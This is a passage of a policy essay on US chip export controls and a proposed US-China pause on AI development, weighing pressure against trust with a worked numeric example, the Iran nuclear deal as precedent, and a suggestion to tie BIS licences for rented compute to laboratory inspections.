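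One can argue from the same facts that the controls prove bad faith. Washington issued its November chip rule just before the Shenzhen summit. A Chinese official could conclude that the United States will use any advantage it has, and that a pause would be one more way to hold China back. If the Chinese government felt cornered, it might well spend more on chips and trust treaties less.

The two effects can cancel out. In the example above, before any tightening, China needs relief worth 7 and values a promise of 10 at 6, so the deal falls short by 1. Suppose new controls lower N by 3, so that China needs only 4, but also cut its confidence in American promises from 60 to 30 per cent. China then values the same promise at 3, and the deal still falls short by 1.

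Iran's experience supports both arguments. Heavy sanctions helped bring it to the 2015 nuclear agreement, in which it accepted limits on its nuclear program and inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored the sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. China is much harder to pressure because it can stop exports of critical minerals, and its leaders have seen Iran lose the relief it was promised.

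Pressure would work better if Washington said in advance which controls it would lift in return for which limits, and delivered some of the relief at the start. BIS could do part of this with its existing licences, for example by approving rentals above the November threshold for Chinese companies whose laboratories accepted inspection, and withdrawing approval if they refused a visit. That would give Beijing a reason to join, and Washington would lose little if the deal failed. But all of this relief would be rented computing, the kind China has least reason to trust.
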